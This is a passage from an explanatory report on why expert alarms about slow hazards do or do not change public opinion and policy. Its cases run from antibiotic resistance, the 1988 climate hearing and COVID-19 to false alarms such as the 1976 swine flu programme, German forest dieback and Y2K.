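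Campaigns can also backfire. Marco Haenssgen and colleagues held an educational activity about antibiotics in two villages in Laos and surveyed 1,130 adults before and after it. Participants learned more about drug resistance, but their attitudes hardly changed. They also seemed to get more antibiotics from clinics afterwards, perhaps because they had heard that clinics were the proper place to get them. Only 58 people took part in the activity, so the study doesn't prove that it caused harm, but the result is a reason for caution.

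Feedback to doctors does little where people buy antibiotics without seeing one. In the WHO survey, only 56 percent of Russians who had recently taken antibiotics had got them from a doctor or nurse, compared with 93 percent of South Africans. In poor countries, many people die because they cannot get antibiotics, so a campaign that frightened people away from the drugs could cost lives. Naghavi and colleagues forecast that better care for severe infections, including better access to existing drugs, could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, while new drugs against the hardest-to-treat group of bacteria would prevent about 11 million. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the first includes deaths that have nothing to do with resistance.

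### The 2024 declaration

Governments have set targets without much pressure from voters. In September 2024, at a second high-level UN meeting, they agreed to cut annual deaths associated with resistance to 10 percent below the 2019 figure of 4.95 million by 2030. They also agreed that at least 70 percent of the antibiotics people take should come from a WHO list of basic drugs less likely to drive resistance, and that at least 60 percent of countries should have funded national plans by 2030.

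Estimates for 2021 put the world about halfway to the target of a 10 percent cut in deaths. But Naghavi and colleagues suspect that much of the fall was temporary, because people caught fewer infections during COVID-19 restrictions and some who might have died of resistant infections died of the virus instead. They expect attributable deaths to rise to 1.28 million by 2030, over 150,000 more than the target would allow.

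Funding is the weakest part of the plan. In 2023 only about 11 percent of countries were funding their national plans, according to a survey that Naghavi and colleagues cite, and the declaration set a goal of just $100 million in international funding to help raise that share. In July 2025 the British government said it would end the Fleming Fund, which had helped poorer countries build laboratories to track resistance and had helped pay for both global studies of deaths from resistance.

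## Whether dramatic events close the gap

Disasters have changed policy less reliably than many people in Immerwahr's focus groups expected. They thought that only a catastrophe would make Americans change how they lived. A man in Des Moines compared Americans to smokers, who find it hard to quit until they have a heart attack. This view does fit much of the psychology of slow hazards, since a disaster gives many people a vivid experience at once and often someone to blame.

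### Focusing events and the attention cycle

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws public and political attention to a hazard. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in 1984 as part of a theory of how issues reach a government's agenda. He described three separate streams: problems, policies that specialists have already worked out, and politics, which includes elections and the national mood. When the streams meet, a "window" opens briefly and advocates can get a policy adopted. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), Kingdon thought statistics alone were often not enough, and a problem needed a push from a crisis, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's own experience.

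Thomas Birkland, who studies the politics of disasters, considers this definition too broad (Birkland, 2018). He defines a "potential focusing event" as one that is sudden, relatively rare and harmful, or a sign of worse harm to come. It affects a particular place or group, and policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. He calls it "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand whether it will have any effect.

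*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most dramatic events changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Interest groups then often tried to expand the issue or contain it. An event strengthens the case for action, but advocates still have to make that case. In his 1997 book *After Disaster*, Birkland contrasted earthquakes with hurricanes. Seismologists and engineers had long pressed for earthquake research and safer buildings, so they could use each new earthquake to support their case. Hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates, and Congress responded mostly with relief.

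DeLeo and colleagues add that a single event rarely opens a window for policy change. More often, experience accumulates over several events. Many areas of policy also resist change because a few organisations control how people define the problem and who decides what to do about it. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces this idea of a "policy monopoly" to the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones.

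The economist Anthony Downs (1972) described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" in which public attention to a problem rises and then fades. In the pre-problem stage, conditions are bad and some experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed. In the second stage, often after a dramatic event, the public becomes alarmed and is confident that society can solve the problem quickly. In the third, people realise that a solution would be expensive and that millions of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. In the fourth, interest declines as people become discouraged, bored or unwilling to think about the problem. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets less attention than at its peak but more than before its discovery, and the agencies and programmes created while interest was high usually survive.

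Downs thought the issue-attention cycle was most likely for problems that hurt a minority, result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not exciting in themselves. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) compared public concern with changes in government organisations and found that reorganisation peaked during or immediately after the period of greatest concern, so advocates who need new institutions have little time to get them.

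### The summer of 1988

James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, told Congress in 1986 and 1987 that major warming was certain. *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2026), a history from the American Institute of Physics, describes how reporters largely ignored his November 1987 testimony, when a severe winter storm filled the newspapers. Hansen suggested to Senator Timothy Wirth's staff that a hearing might work better in hot weather, and they scheduled the next one for the summer.

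On 23 June 1988, with much of the country in drought, the temperature in Washington reached 98°F. Hansen told the senators he was 99 percent confident that a long-term warming trend was under way, and that he strongly suspected the greenhouse effect was the cause. He had delivered much the same message seven months earlier, so the weather probably explains much of the difference in coverage. It doesn't explain all of it, because he also spoke more forcefully in June and told reporters it was time to "stop waffling".

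James Hansen told the U.S. Senate (1988) that warming made droughts like that year's more likely but could not be blamed for a specific one. The Associated Press put this caveat in the first sentence of its original report, which it republished for the thirtieth anniversary (Associated Press, 2018). Other reporters confused his claims, and some wrote that he was virtually certain the greenhouse effect had caused the drought.

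American newspapers published about ten times as many articles on global warming in 1988 as in 1987, and members of Congress introduced about 32 bills dealing with climate. One, from Senator Robert Stafford, would have halved carbon dioxide emissions by 2000. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Greenhouse Effect" (1988) reported that J. Bennett Johnston, a senator allied with the oil industry, had surprised colleagues by backing another of the bills and promised to start legislating in 1989. Stafford's bill did not pass. In 1990 Congress passed a law to coordinate climate research, and by 2000 American emissions had risen by more than a tenth.

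Polls show a smaller change than newspaper coverage does. In September 1988, 58 percent of Americans said they had heard or read about the greenhouse effect, up from 38 percent in 1981. But AIP estimates that about half had heard of it by the start of that summer, so the drought and the hearing may account for fewer than ten points of the increase. The share who called it "very serious" also grew in Roper's polls over the next two years, but much of that increase probably reflected a general rise in environmental worry.

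Gallup first asked how much people worried about global warming in May 1989, almost a year after the hearing, so it has no earlier figure. The share who worried "a great deal" fell five points in April 1990, recovered by 1991 and had fallen to 24 percent by 1997. Some of this movement was noise. The share rose from 28 to 34 percent between March and April 1999, and it is hard to see what could have changed so many minds in a month.

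The years after 1988 mostly followed Downs's cycle. The weather returned to normal, the next winter was cold, and editors wanted new stories. But press coverage settled at a much higher level than in the early 1980s. *Nature* and *Science*, which had published one or two significant climate articles a year, soon published almost one a week.

Boredom explains only part of the decline. In 1989 large companies in the oil, car and other industries formed the Global Climate Coalition, which spent tens of millions of dollars over the next decade opposing action on warming. This is what Birkland meant by groups trying to contain an issue. News coverage also changed. Before 1988, about three-quarters of climate articles in leading American newspapers described the problem and its causes. By the early 1990s more than half dealt with proposed remedies or moral judgments, and reporters relied less on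 scientists and more on people with a political position. The summer of 1988 made global warming widely known but also helped turn it into a political dispute that later kept the gap open.

### What extreme weather does to opinion

Brulle and colleagues' 2012 study of 74 surveys tested whether repeated disasters gradually make people more concerned about climate change. Extreme weather had no detectable effect on national concern, whereas arguments between party leaders did. But the study measured concern as a national average for each quarter, which a flood that alarmed one county would barely change.

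Researchers who match people with their local weather find small effects on views of climate change. Patrick Egan and Megan Mullin found in 2012 that Americans became one percentage point more likely to say there was solid evidence of warming for every 3.1°F that the past week had been above normal. At that rate, a week 10°F warmer than normal would add about three points, compared with a gap of 62 points between Democrats and Republicans on the cause of warming in 2026. David Konisky and colleagues (2016) compared survey answers with records of floods, storms, droughts and heat, and found that people who had recently lived through more extreme weather were modestly more concerned about climate change. Weather over longer periods made no difference.

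Peter Howe and colleagues reviewed 73 papers in 2019 on how weather affects opinion about climate change. They found mixed evidence, with some support for a weak effect of local temperatures and extreme weather. The studies measured weather and opinion in so many different ways that they are hard to compare, so an average effect would mean little.

Larger effects seem to depend on how close people are to the event and on their politics. Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger found that support for costly climate measures on Californian ballots was 5 to 6 percentage points higher in neighbourhoods within 5 kilometres of a recent wildfire. The effect almost disappeared beyond 15 kilometres and came mostly from Democratic areas. A fire apparently made people who already connected fires with climate change more willing to support these measures, but did little to persuade others.

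In a 2025 study of nearly 72,000 people in 68 countries, Viktoria Cologna and colleagues found that living in a place exposed to extreme weather generally did not predict support for climate policies, but believing that climate change had affected the weather did. People who already favour such policies may be quicker to blame climate change for extreme weather, so the link does not prove that teaching people about the cause would win support.

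People also get used to unusual weather. Frances Moore and colleagues found that people posted less about unusual temperatures on Twitter as those temperatures recurred. They seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier. If so, people's sense of normal shifts as the climate warms, and a heat wave that shocks a city this year may attract little comment if it returns every summer for a decade.

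### COVID-19 as a test

A pandemic that killed millions and closed schools and businesses should have had a far larger effect than a drought. DeLeo and colleagues found that COVID-19 met two of the conditions in Birkland's definition, being rare and harmful, but not the others. It was not sudden, since Chinese officials reported a cluster of cases three weeks before the first American case. It was not confined to one place, and officials knew about it before most of the public did. It still dominated attention in Congress and the *New York Times* far more than SARS, Ebola or influenza had.

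Between March and August 2020, Congress enacted 11 laws in response to Covid-19, including a $2 trillion relief package. The laws funded relief, testing and treatment or relaxed the rules of existing programmes, and none aimed to prevent another pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues thought Congress would probably reform public health once the emergency had passed, as it had reformed aviation security after the 11 September 2001 attacks.

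In March 2022 President Biden asked Congress for $88 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress did not approve the plan. That December it passed a law that created a White House pandemic office and required the Senate to confirm future heads of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but lawmakers dropped a proposal for an independent inquiry like the one that followed the September 11 attacks. In August 2025 the health department cancelled 22 vaccine projects, worth nearly $500 million, that used the mRNA technology behind the most widely used American COVID-19 vaccines.

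Public concern also faded quickly. In Pew's January surveys, 78 percent of Americans called dealing with the coronavirus a top priority for the government in 2021, 60 percent in 2022 and 26 percent in 2023. Vaccines and immunity had made the virus less deadly, so most of this fall was reasonable. But it also meant few voters were asking for protection against the next virus.

International efforts went further, at least in formal commitments. In 2022 the WHO and the World Bank estimated that the world needed an extra $10.5 billion a year in international funding for preparedness. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank set up that year, began with about $2 billion in total. Governments also negotiated a treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, and adopted it by consensus in May 2025 after a committee vote of 124 to 0 with 11 abstentions. Participating vaccine makers would give the WHO access to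 20 percent of their production during a pandemic, at least half of it as donations.

To reach agreement, governments postponed the hardest question, which was how countries that share samples of dangerous pathogens would benefit from the resulting drugs and vaccines. No country can sign the agreement until governments adopt an annex on this question, and 60 countries must then ratify it before it takes effect. More than five years after the first cases, governments had agreed on a text, but it was not yet in force. The United States, which had announced in January 2025 that it would leave the WHO, took no part in the final talks.

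Part of the political reaction was against public health itself. By September 2021, according to Kaiser Health News, at least 26 American states had passed laws that permanently weakened officials' public health powers. Measles vaccination among children starting school fell from 95.2 percent in the 2019–20 school year to 92.5 percent five years later, though missed appointments during the pandemic may explain some of this. The WHO agreement states that it gives the organisation no power to impose lockdowns or vaccine mandates, because opponents in several countries had claimed that it would.

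Sandman's idea of outrage helps to explain the reaction. Americans disagreed about whether anyone was to blame for the virus, and many came to believe it had escaped from a laboratory. But identifiable officials imposed school closures and vaccine mandates on people who had not agreed to them. A disaster can therefore make people angry at those trying to control it, especially when the measures are as disruptive as the disaster itself.

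### Experts changed their rankings too

COVID-19 also raised experts' concern about infectious disease, even though scientists had warned of a pandemic for decades. *Too Big to Ignore* (Wynes, Garard and Fajardo, 2022) compared a worldwide survey of scientists with the World Economic Forum's survey, whose respondents mostly know business and economics. Both groups rated 35 global risks, and both ranked infectious disease higher than in earlier years.

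The scientists' other priorities remained, with failure to act on climate change among the leading risks in both surveys. When the scientists named risks that decisions in the next ten years could make irreversible, they mentioned climate inaction more than three times as often as the next answer, biodiversity loss. Environmental specialists were overrepresented in the sample, but after a statistical adjustment, a respondent's field did not predict concern about environmental risks.

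Wynes and colleagues also found that respondents tended to rate more damaging risks as more likely, with a correlation of 0.48. One possible reason is that experts, like other people, judge a risk more probable if examples come easily to mind. The Forum's later reports fit this explanation. Infectious disease ranked tenth by impact in the 2020 report and first in 2021, but by 2023 it was no longer among the ten most severe risks over either the next two years or the next ten. The Forum changed its questions between these reports, so the rankings are only roughly comparable. But a pandemic was hardly less likely in 2023 than in 2019, so the respondents seem to have gone through an attention cycle, as the public does.

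### Why some events changed policy

Events that led to lasting rules tended to have a clear cause, a remedy that was ready to use, someone people could hold responsible, and an organised group to press the case. The tanker Exxon Valdez had all four. Its oil spill in 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. Other cases met fewer of the conditions, and two of them had no dramatic event at all:

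| Case | Clear cause | Ready remedy | Someone responsible | Organised advocates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone hole, 1985 | From 1987 | Partly | CFC makers | Yes | Treaty, then a phase-out |
| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | Yes | Yes | Ship's owner | Yes | Oil Pollution Act |
| Watras house, 1984 | Yes | Yes | Nobody | Few | Official advice, little testing |
| Drought, 1988 | Disputed | No | Everybody | Yes, on both sides | Research law |
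| COVID-19, 2020 | Yes | Partly | Disputed | Few | Relief, little prevention |
| CFC sprays, 1974–78 (no event) | Disputed | Yes | CFC makers | Yes | Ban on most uses |
| Antimicrobial resistance (no event) | Yes | Partly | Nobody in particular | Few | Targets with little money |

The American ban on CFC sprays shows that a dramatic event is not necessary if there is a remedy, a responsible industry and an organised group, and that regulators can act before scientists have settled the cause. The drought of 1988 shows that a dramatic event is not enough without a remedy.

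Of the conditions in the table, having a responsible party is the one most consistently associated with binding rules, but cost may explain some of this pattern. When a company is responsible, legislators can make it pay, at least at first. Homeowners pay for radon repairs, and nearly everyone pays to cut carbon dioxide emissions. Downs expected people to lose interest when they faced such costs. But cost is not the whole explanation, since airline passengers accepted expensive and inconvenient security checks after the 2001 attacks.

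These judgments were made in hindsight, and it is easy to call a remedy "ready" after a government has used it. A few well-known cases cannot show which condition matters most. Some cases also fit the list badly. School shootings in the United States have an obvious perpetrator and organised campaigners, but DeLeo and colleagues note that they do not often lead to policy change. Advocates on each side flood the debate with their own account of the problem. South Korea expanded its disease testing after the 2015 MERS outbreak without a large public campaign, because health officials had the authority to act on what they had learned.

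A dramatic event can change policy without bringing the public closer to the experts' priorities. The Exxon Valdez spill led to a major law, but it moved the public's views further from those of the EPA's scientific advisers. Such events draw attention to the harm people can see, whether or not specialists consider it the most serious.

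## Expert alarms that proved overstated

Ozone depletion, climate change, household radon, pandemics and antimicrobial resistance all turned out to be real hazards. But experts have also predicted famines, epidemics and forest die-offs that never happened, so judging their record by those five alone would overstate how often their alarm is justified.

### Sorting the warnings

A harm that fails to appear can mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

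| Class | Meaning | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | The harm would not have come even if nobody had acted | Places that did nothing were unharmed, or tests showed that the feared process does not work |
| Averted hazard | The harm did not come because people acted | Harm appeared where people did not act, or grew until they did |
| Right direction, wrong size or date | Harm came, but less of it or later | Counts of the actual harm |
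| Not yet testable | The warning had the form "if this happens, that will follow", and the first part has not happened | Only indirect evidence about the steps in between |

Ozone depletion is the clearest example of an averted hazard, because ozone losses grew while CFCs accumulated and levelled off after governments cut production. The projection of 10 million deaths a year from antimicrobial resistance was probably correct that deaths would increase but wrong about how much.

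Alarms are harder to classify when experts said only that something might happen. If they correctly give ten unrelated hazards a 10 percent chance each, there is a 35 percent chance (0.9^10) that none of them occurs. One quiet year is therefore not enough to show that such a warning was mistaken. A single warning may also contain several claims that need to be classified separately.

### Ehrlich's famines

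The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich opened his 1968 book *The Population Bomb* by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, whatever emergency measures governments took. Famines in that decade, including those in Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Cambodia, killed a few million.

Ehrlich's famine forecast was wrong mainly because harvests grew faster than he expected. Indian farmers had begun planting high-yielding wheat that the American agronomist Norman Borlaug and his team had bred in Mexico, and India's wheat crop rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. Many of the people behind this work also feared famine, so the general danger was partly one that was averted. Ehrlich's own forecast was still wrong, because he had said that no crash programme could prevent the deaths.

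He also treated famine mainly as a shortage of food per person. The economist Amartya Sen later showed that Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974, its famine year, than in the years just before and after. Floods had cost farm labourers their wages while the price of rice rose, so they could not afford to eat.

In 2009 Paul and Anne Ehrlich defended *The Population Bomb*, arguing that new high-yield crops had only postponed the famines it predicted. That argument can't be tested because it gives no date, but the book's forecast of mass famine in the 1970s was wrong.

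Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* was not a case of scientists being more alarmed than the public. The book sold more than two million copies, and Ehrlich was a regular guest on American television. He was a specialist in butterflies, and many agricultural economists were less gloomy than he was.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1974 eleven molecular biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms). They worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for experiments judged more dangerous, and the US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules the next year.

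Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe of the NIH tested the fear that bacteria carrying recombinant DNA could spread disease. Their team put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into gut bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. Almost none of the mice became infected, although the virus itself infects them easily. The NIH relaxed its rules from 1978, laboratories did far more recombinant DNA work with fewer precautions, and no epidemic followed.

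The original fear was therefore a false alarm, and few warnings have been tested so directly. But the test covered one virus in a weakened laboratory strain of bacteria, so it does not show that every altered microbe is safe. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive for mice reported that they had accidentally made the mousepox virus much deadlier.

Scientists were at first more worried than the public about recombinant DNA research, but within about two years the reverse was true. Few people outside the field had heard of the possible hazards in 1974. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT for several months. By then, many of the scientists who had raised the alarm thought it was exaggerated.

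### Swine flu, 1976

In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a respiratory infection, and one died after a forced march. The cause was a new strain of influenza that resembled the 1918 virus. According to *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner for the European Environment Agency, the outbreak frightened specialists because it fitted three theories: that a new strain appears at a low level late in one season and returns as an epidemic in the next, that epidemics come every 11 years, and that deadly strains return after 60 or 70 years.

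All three theories rested on a handful of past epidemics, so they were less independent than they looked. The 11-year pattern also did not fit well, because the previous epidemics had come in 1946, 1957 and 1968, which would put the next one in 1979.

In March President Ford met the country's leading influenza experts, who unanimously backed vaccinating everyone, and he asked Congress for $135 million. One member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. British researchers later gave the virus to six volunteers, and four developed only minor symptoms, which suggested a milder threat.

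About 40 million of 200 million Americans had been vaccinated when the Center for Disease Control suspended the programme in December. The agency had received 107 reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes paralysing nerve disease, including six deaths. The rate was between one in 100,000 and one in 200,000 among vaccinated people, and under one in a million among the rest. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter. The case counts as a false alarm because vaccination cannot explain the virus's absence, since four-fifths of Americans and nearly everyone abroad had not received the vaccine.

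The 1976 U.S. swine flu vaccination program may have been a reasonable bet. According to Hansen and Tickner, the 1957 pandemic had cost the country $7 billion and the 1968 pandemic $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of such a loss, spending $135 million would pay for itself on average when the chance of a pandemic was above about 4 percent, using the 1957 figure, or 7 percent, using the 1968 figure, before counting any lives saved. After the government settled thousands of lawsuits, the total cost was nearer $225 million, which raises those thresholds to about 6 and 12 percent. Members of the advisory committee later said they had thought the chance was between 2 and 20 percent, but nobody asked them for a number at the time.

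In *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) reviewed the swine flu vaccination programme for the next health secretary. They criticised the specialists for putting too much trust in theories based on little evidence, and officials for not planning when to reconsider. Storing the vaccine would have delayed protection if the virus had spread, but it would have exposed nobody to side effects while the evidence was still coming in.

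The public was less alarmed than the experts. In a Gallup poll that summer, nearly everyone had heard of the programme, but only about half intended to have the injection.

### Germany's forests

In 1981 the magazine *Der Spiegel* told West Germans that their forests were dying. It quoted Bernhard Ulrich, a soil scientist at the University of Göttingen, who expected the first large forests to die within five years. He had measured how acid rain from burning coal changed the soil, and believed it released aluminium that poisoned tree roots.

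Acid pollution killed forests on mountains near the Czech border, downwind of power plants that burned brown coal, but forests elsewhere grew. Pekka Kauppi and colleagues calculated in 1992 that the volume of standing wood in Europe's forests had risen by about a quarter since 1971.

In 1983 Germany ordered its large power plants to remove sulphur from their smoke, but the timing suggests that this did not avert the hazard. Most plants installed the equipment only in the second half of the decade, after Ulrich's five years had largely passed. The yearly surveys of tree damage, which rate how thin each tree's crown looks, do not show a benefit from the cuts either. They classed nearly a quarter of West German trees as clearly damaged in 1984 and more than a third of German trees in 2023, after sulphur emissions had fallen by over 90 percent. Thin crowns must have had other causes, such as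 drought and age, and nobody had measured crown thinness nationally before the alarm.

Acid rain damaged some forests, but the forecast that it would destroy a whole country's forests was a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner list acid rain as a real risk, partly because an American research programme found that it had harmed high-altitude spruce and fir forests, although most American forests showed no known damage.

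West Germans were very alarmed about their forests, at least as much as most of the scientists were. Since 2018, drought and bark beetles have killed around half a million hectares of German forest, a loss nobody had forecast in 1981.

### The year 2000 problem

Programmers once saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. The consultant Peter de Jager warned in 1993 that this could disable banks, power stations and governments. The research firm Gartner estimated the worldwide cost of repairs at $300 billion to $600 billion, and the United States spent about $100 billion of that. Very little went wrong when 2000 arrived.

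Countries and businesses that made few Y2K repairs help show whether the repairs prevented a disaster. Italy and South Korea started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain, but neither had noticeably more trouble. The Australian economist John Quiggin also pointed to the many small businesses that had done nothing and opened as usual, and concluded that most organisations could have waited and fixed what broke.

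Countries that spent little on the year 2000 problem are a weaker comparison than they seem, because they relied less on old, custom-written software and could install corrected products that American firms had paid to develop. Some uncorrected errors did harm. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women because its software got their ages wrong.

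The public was slow to notice the Year 2000 computer problem, so in the mid-1990s experts were more worried about it than the public was. American concern rose, then fell during 1999 as governments and companies reported progress. Repairs to the old systems that ran banks and governments probably averted real trouble, but much of the remaining spending achieved little.

### Influenza in 2005 and 2009

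In September 2005 David Nabarro, the United Nations' newly appointed coordinator for bird flu, said that a new influenza pandemic could kill between 5 million and 150 million people. That was 0.08 to 2.3 percent of the 6.5 billion people then alive. The low end was similar to the death rate in a mild pandemic, and the high end approached that of 1918. A day later the WHO, for which he had been working, said that 2 million to 7.4 million deaths was a more reasonable basis for planning.

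The H5N1 virus that prompted the warning had killed about 60 people at the time and fewer than 500 by 2025. The forecast applied only if the virus began to spread easily between people. It has not, so the predicted range of deaths remains untested. The range would be hard to prove wrong in any case, because its top is 30 times its bottom. COVID-19, caused by a different kind of virus, led to about 22 million extra deaths, which falls within it. Many people worried about eating chicken, which was safe if properly cooked, and poultry sales in Italy fell by about 70 percent in early 2006.

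A new H1N1 virus appeared in Mexico and the United States in spring 2009 and reached more than 30 countries within weeks, according to the National Academies' *The Domestic and International Impacts of the 2009-H1N1 Influenza A Pandemic*. The WHO declared a pandemic, its highest level of alert, on 11 June. In July British officials published a worst case of 65,000 deaths, but the country recorded 457. American scientific advisers considered 30,000 to 90,000 deaths plausible in the United States, but the toll was later estimated at about 12,500. Researchers estimated in 2012 that the virus had killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people worldwide.

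Experts were right to warn of an influenza pandemic in 2009 but overestimated its severity. In the first weeks, doctors mostly tested patients who were already very ill, which made the H1N1 virus look deadlier than it was. Many older people also had some immunity from related viruses that circulated before 1957. Critics accused the WHO of exaggerating the threat to benefit vaccine makers. A review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had examined the 1976 US swine flu vaccination programme, found no evidence of this but criticised the WHO for defining pandemics inconsistently.

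People were worried at first, but many no longer were by the time vaccines were ready. About a quarter of Americans and one in twelve French people were vaccinated.

### Nuclear winter

In a nuclear war, burning cities could send soot high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight and cool the ground. Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983) estimated in *Nuclear winter* that an exchange of several thousand megatons could cut light to a few percent of normal and lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. The astronomer and broadcaster Carl Sagan (1983), a member of the team, concluded in an essay that the nuclear powers had to cut their arsenals to a small percentage of their size.

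The warning received wide publicity. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) quotes one person involved in the announcement who thought the American invasion of Grenada had helped, because reporters who could not get near the fighting needed something else to write about. The public already feared nuclear war, so the scientists were adding to an existing fear rather than worrying alone.

Later work reduced the most extreme figures for cooling after a nuclear war. Turco, Toon and colleagues wrote in *Climate and Smoke*, a 1990 reappraisal, that they had first projected average cooling of 10 to 25°C over land, and 30 to 35°C deep inside continents. A 1985 National Research Council study found cooling of 10 to 20°C, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). Cooling of that size would still be catastrophic for farming.

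The current dispute is mostly about soot. In 2007 Brian Toon, Alan Robock and colleagues studied a war in which two countries exploded 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs over cities. They estimated that up to 5 million tonnes of soot would rise and cool the world by about 1.25°C, with effects lasting roughly ten years. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, modelled the fires in a similar war. They found that only 0.20 to 0.24 million tonnes would rise above 12 kilometres, too little to change the climate detectably. But when they put 5 million tonnes into their climate model, the simulated world cooled by up to 2°C. Both teams agree that a lot of soot at high altitude would cool the planet, but their estimates of how much would get there differ by a factor of more than 20.

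Evidence from real fires is mixed on whether smoke can rise high enough to disrupt the climate. Carl Sagan feared in 1991 that smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells would disrupt farming across South Asia, but it stayed too low to do so. In 2017, smoke from Canadian wildfires rose from 12 to 23 kilometres over two months as its dark particles absorbed sunlight and heated the air around them.

The Academies committee did no modelling of its own. It found that the largest uncertainties were about the fires, their smoke, and how people and societies would respond. It noted that many older studies had assumed wars with tens of thousands of large warheads that no longer exist, and chose 2,000 warheads for its largest scenario. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, argues that opinion divides by employer, in that scientists at universities and civilian agencies expect severe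 cooling, while those at weapons laboratories doubt it. He thinks the laboratories benefit from a strategy that severe cooling would undermine, though he accepts that some of their criticisms are sound. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

Nobody can yet test the warning about nuclear winter. The 1983 figures are not established, and the lower estimates that followed do not discredit the warning.

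### Counting false alarms

Individual cases cannot show how often experts are wrong, and few researchers have tried to count. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, began with 88 cases that somebody had called a regulatory false alarm. To count as genuine, a case had to meet two conditions: a government had regulated the hazard, and later evidence showed with at least 67 percent confidence that the suspected risk was absent. Hansen and Tickner's later chapter gives a verdict on every case:

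| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| No government regulated it | 11 |
| Critics had considered only one of the risks | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms led to the swine flu programme, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, delays in approving irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

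Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that many highly uncertain risks were labelled as real. The list of real risks includes monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that American food regulators consider safe. The share of false alarms also depends on how they are defined. The 11 unregulated cases include the claims that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism and that coffee causes pancreatic cancer, which are false alarms in the ordinary sense. If all 11 were false and the 32 unsettled cases are left out, the share rises from 4 in 88 (5 percent) to 15 in 56 (27 percent).

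The sample is also skewed. Much of it came from books and lists by critics of regulation, such as the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997). These critics were looking for false alarms and had no reason to include widely accepted warnings, such as the one about smoking, so the sample should contain too many false alarms. But it also omits scares that faded before anyone wrote about them, which has the opposite effect. Many of the 88 cases began with the public or the press, so they provide little evidence about experts.

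In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, and R.P. Eddy instead examined seven cases of what Shelf Awareness calls "accurate visions of looming disasters", including warnings about Hurricane Katrina and Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. They then drew up criteria for recognising a warning that deserves attention. Clarke told Big Think that the criteria cover the person giving the warning, the decision-maker, the issue and the critics. A credible warner, for example, is a proven expert who relies on data and feels personally responsible for raising the alarm.

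Every past warner in Clarke and Eddy's book was right, so the book doesn't test whether their criteria can separate good warnings from bad ones. Ulrich, a proven expert with years of soil measurements, would have scored well. Clarke and Eddy also applied the criteria to current warnings, including Robock's about nuclear winter. In *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke calls the experts behind such warnings "very likely to be right", but seven successes chosen in hindsight cannot support that claim. Bayesian Investor, in *Book review* (2018), considers Clarke and Eddy better than average at picking warnings to investigate, but doubts that they have explained how they do it.

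It is fairer to use a list that someone else compiled for another purpose. Allan Mazur did this for a book described in Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*. He took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that Edward Lawless had identified earlier, and judged them a generation later, when scientists knew more. The list still omits warnings that never became controversial, which would include most hazards that alarmed scientists more than the public.

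### How much an expert alarm should count

None of these counts gives the chance that a particular alarm is right. To calculate it with Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in light of new evidence, one would need to know how common serious hazards are and how often experts become alarmed about serious and minor ones. As an invented example, suppose that 200 of every 1,000 possible hazards are serious, and that experts become alarmed about 70 percent of the serious ones, or 140, and 20 percent of the 800 minor ones, or 160. Of the 300 alarms, 140 concern serious hazards, so an alarm raises the chance that a hazard is serious from 20 to about 47 percent.

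| Serious hazards (%) | Alarm if serious (%) | Alarm if minor (%) | Chance that an alarm is right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70 | 20 | 47 |
| 5 | 70 | 20 | 16 |
| 50 | 70 | 20 | 78 |
| 20 | 95 | 20 | 54 |
| 20 | 70 | 5 | 78 |
| 20 | 70 | 50 | 26 |

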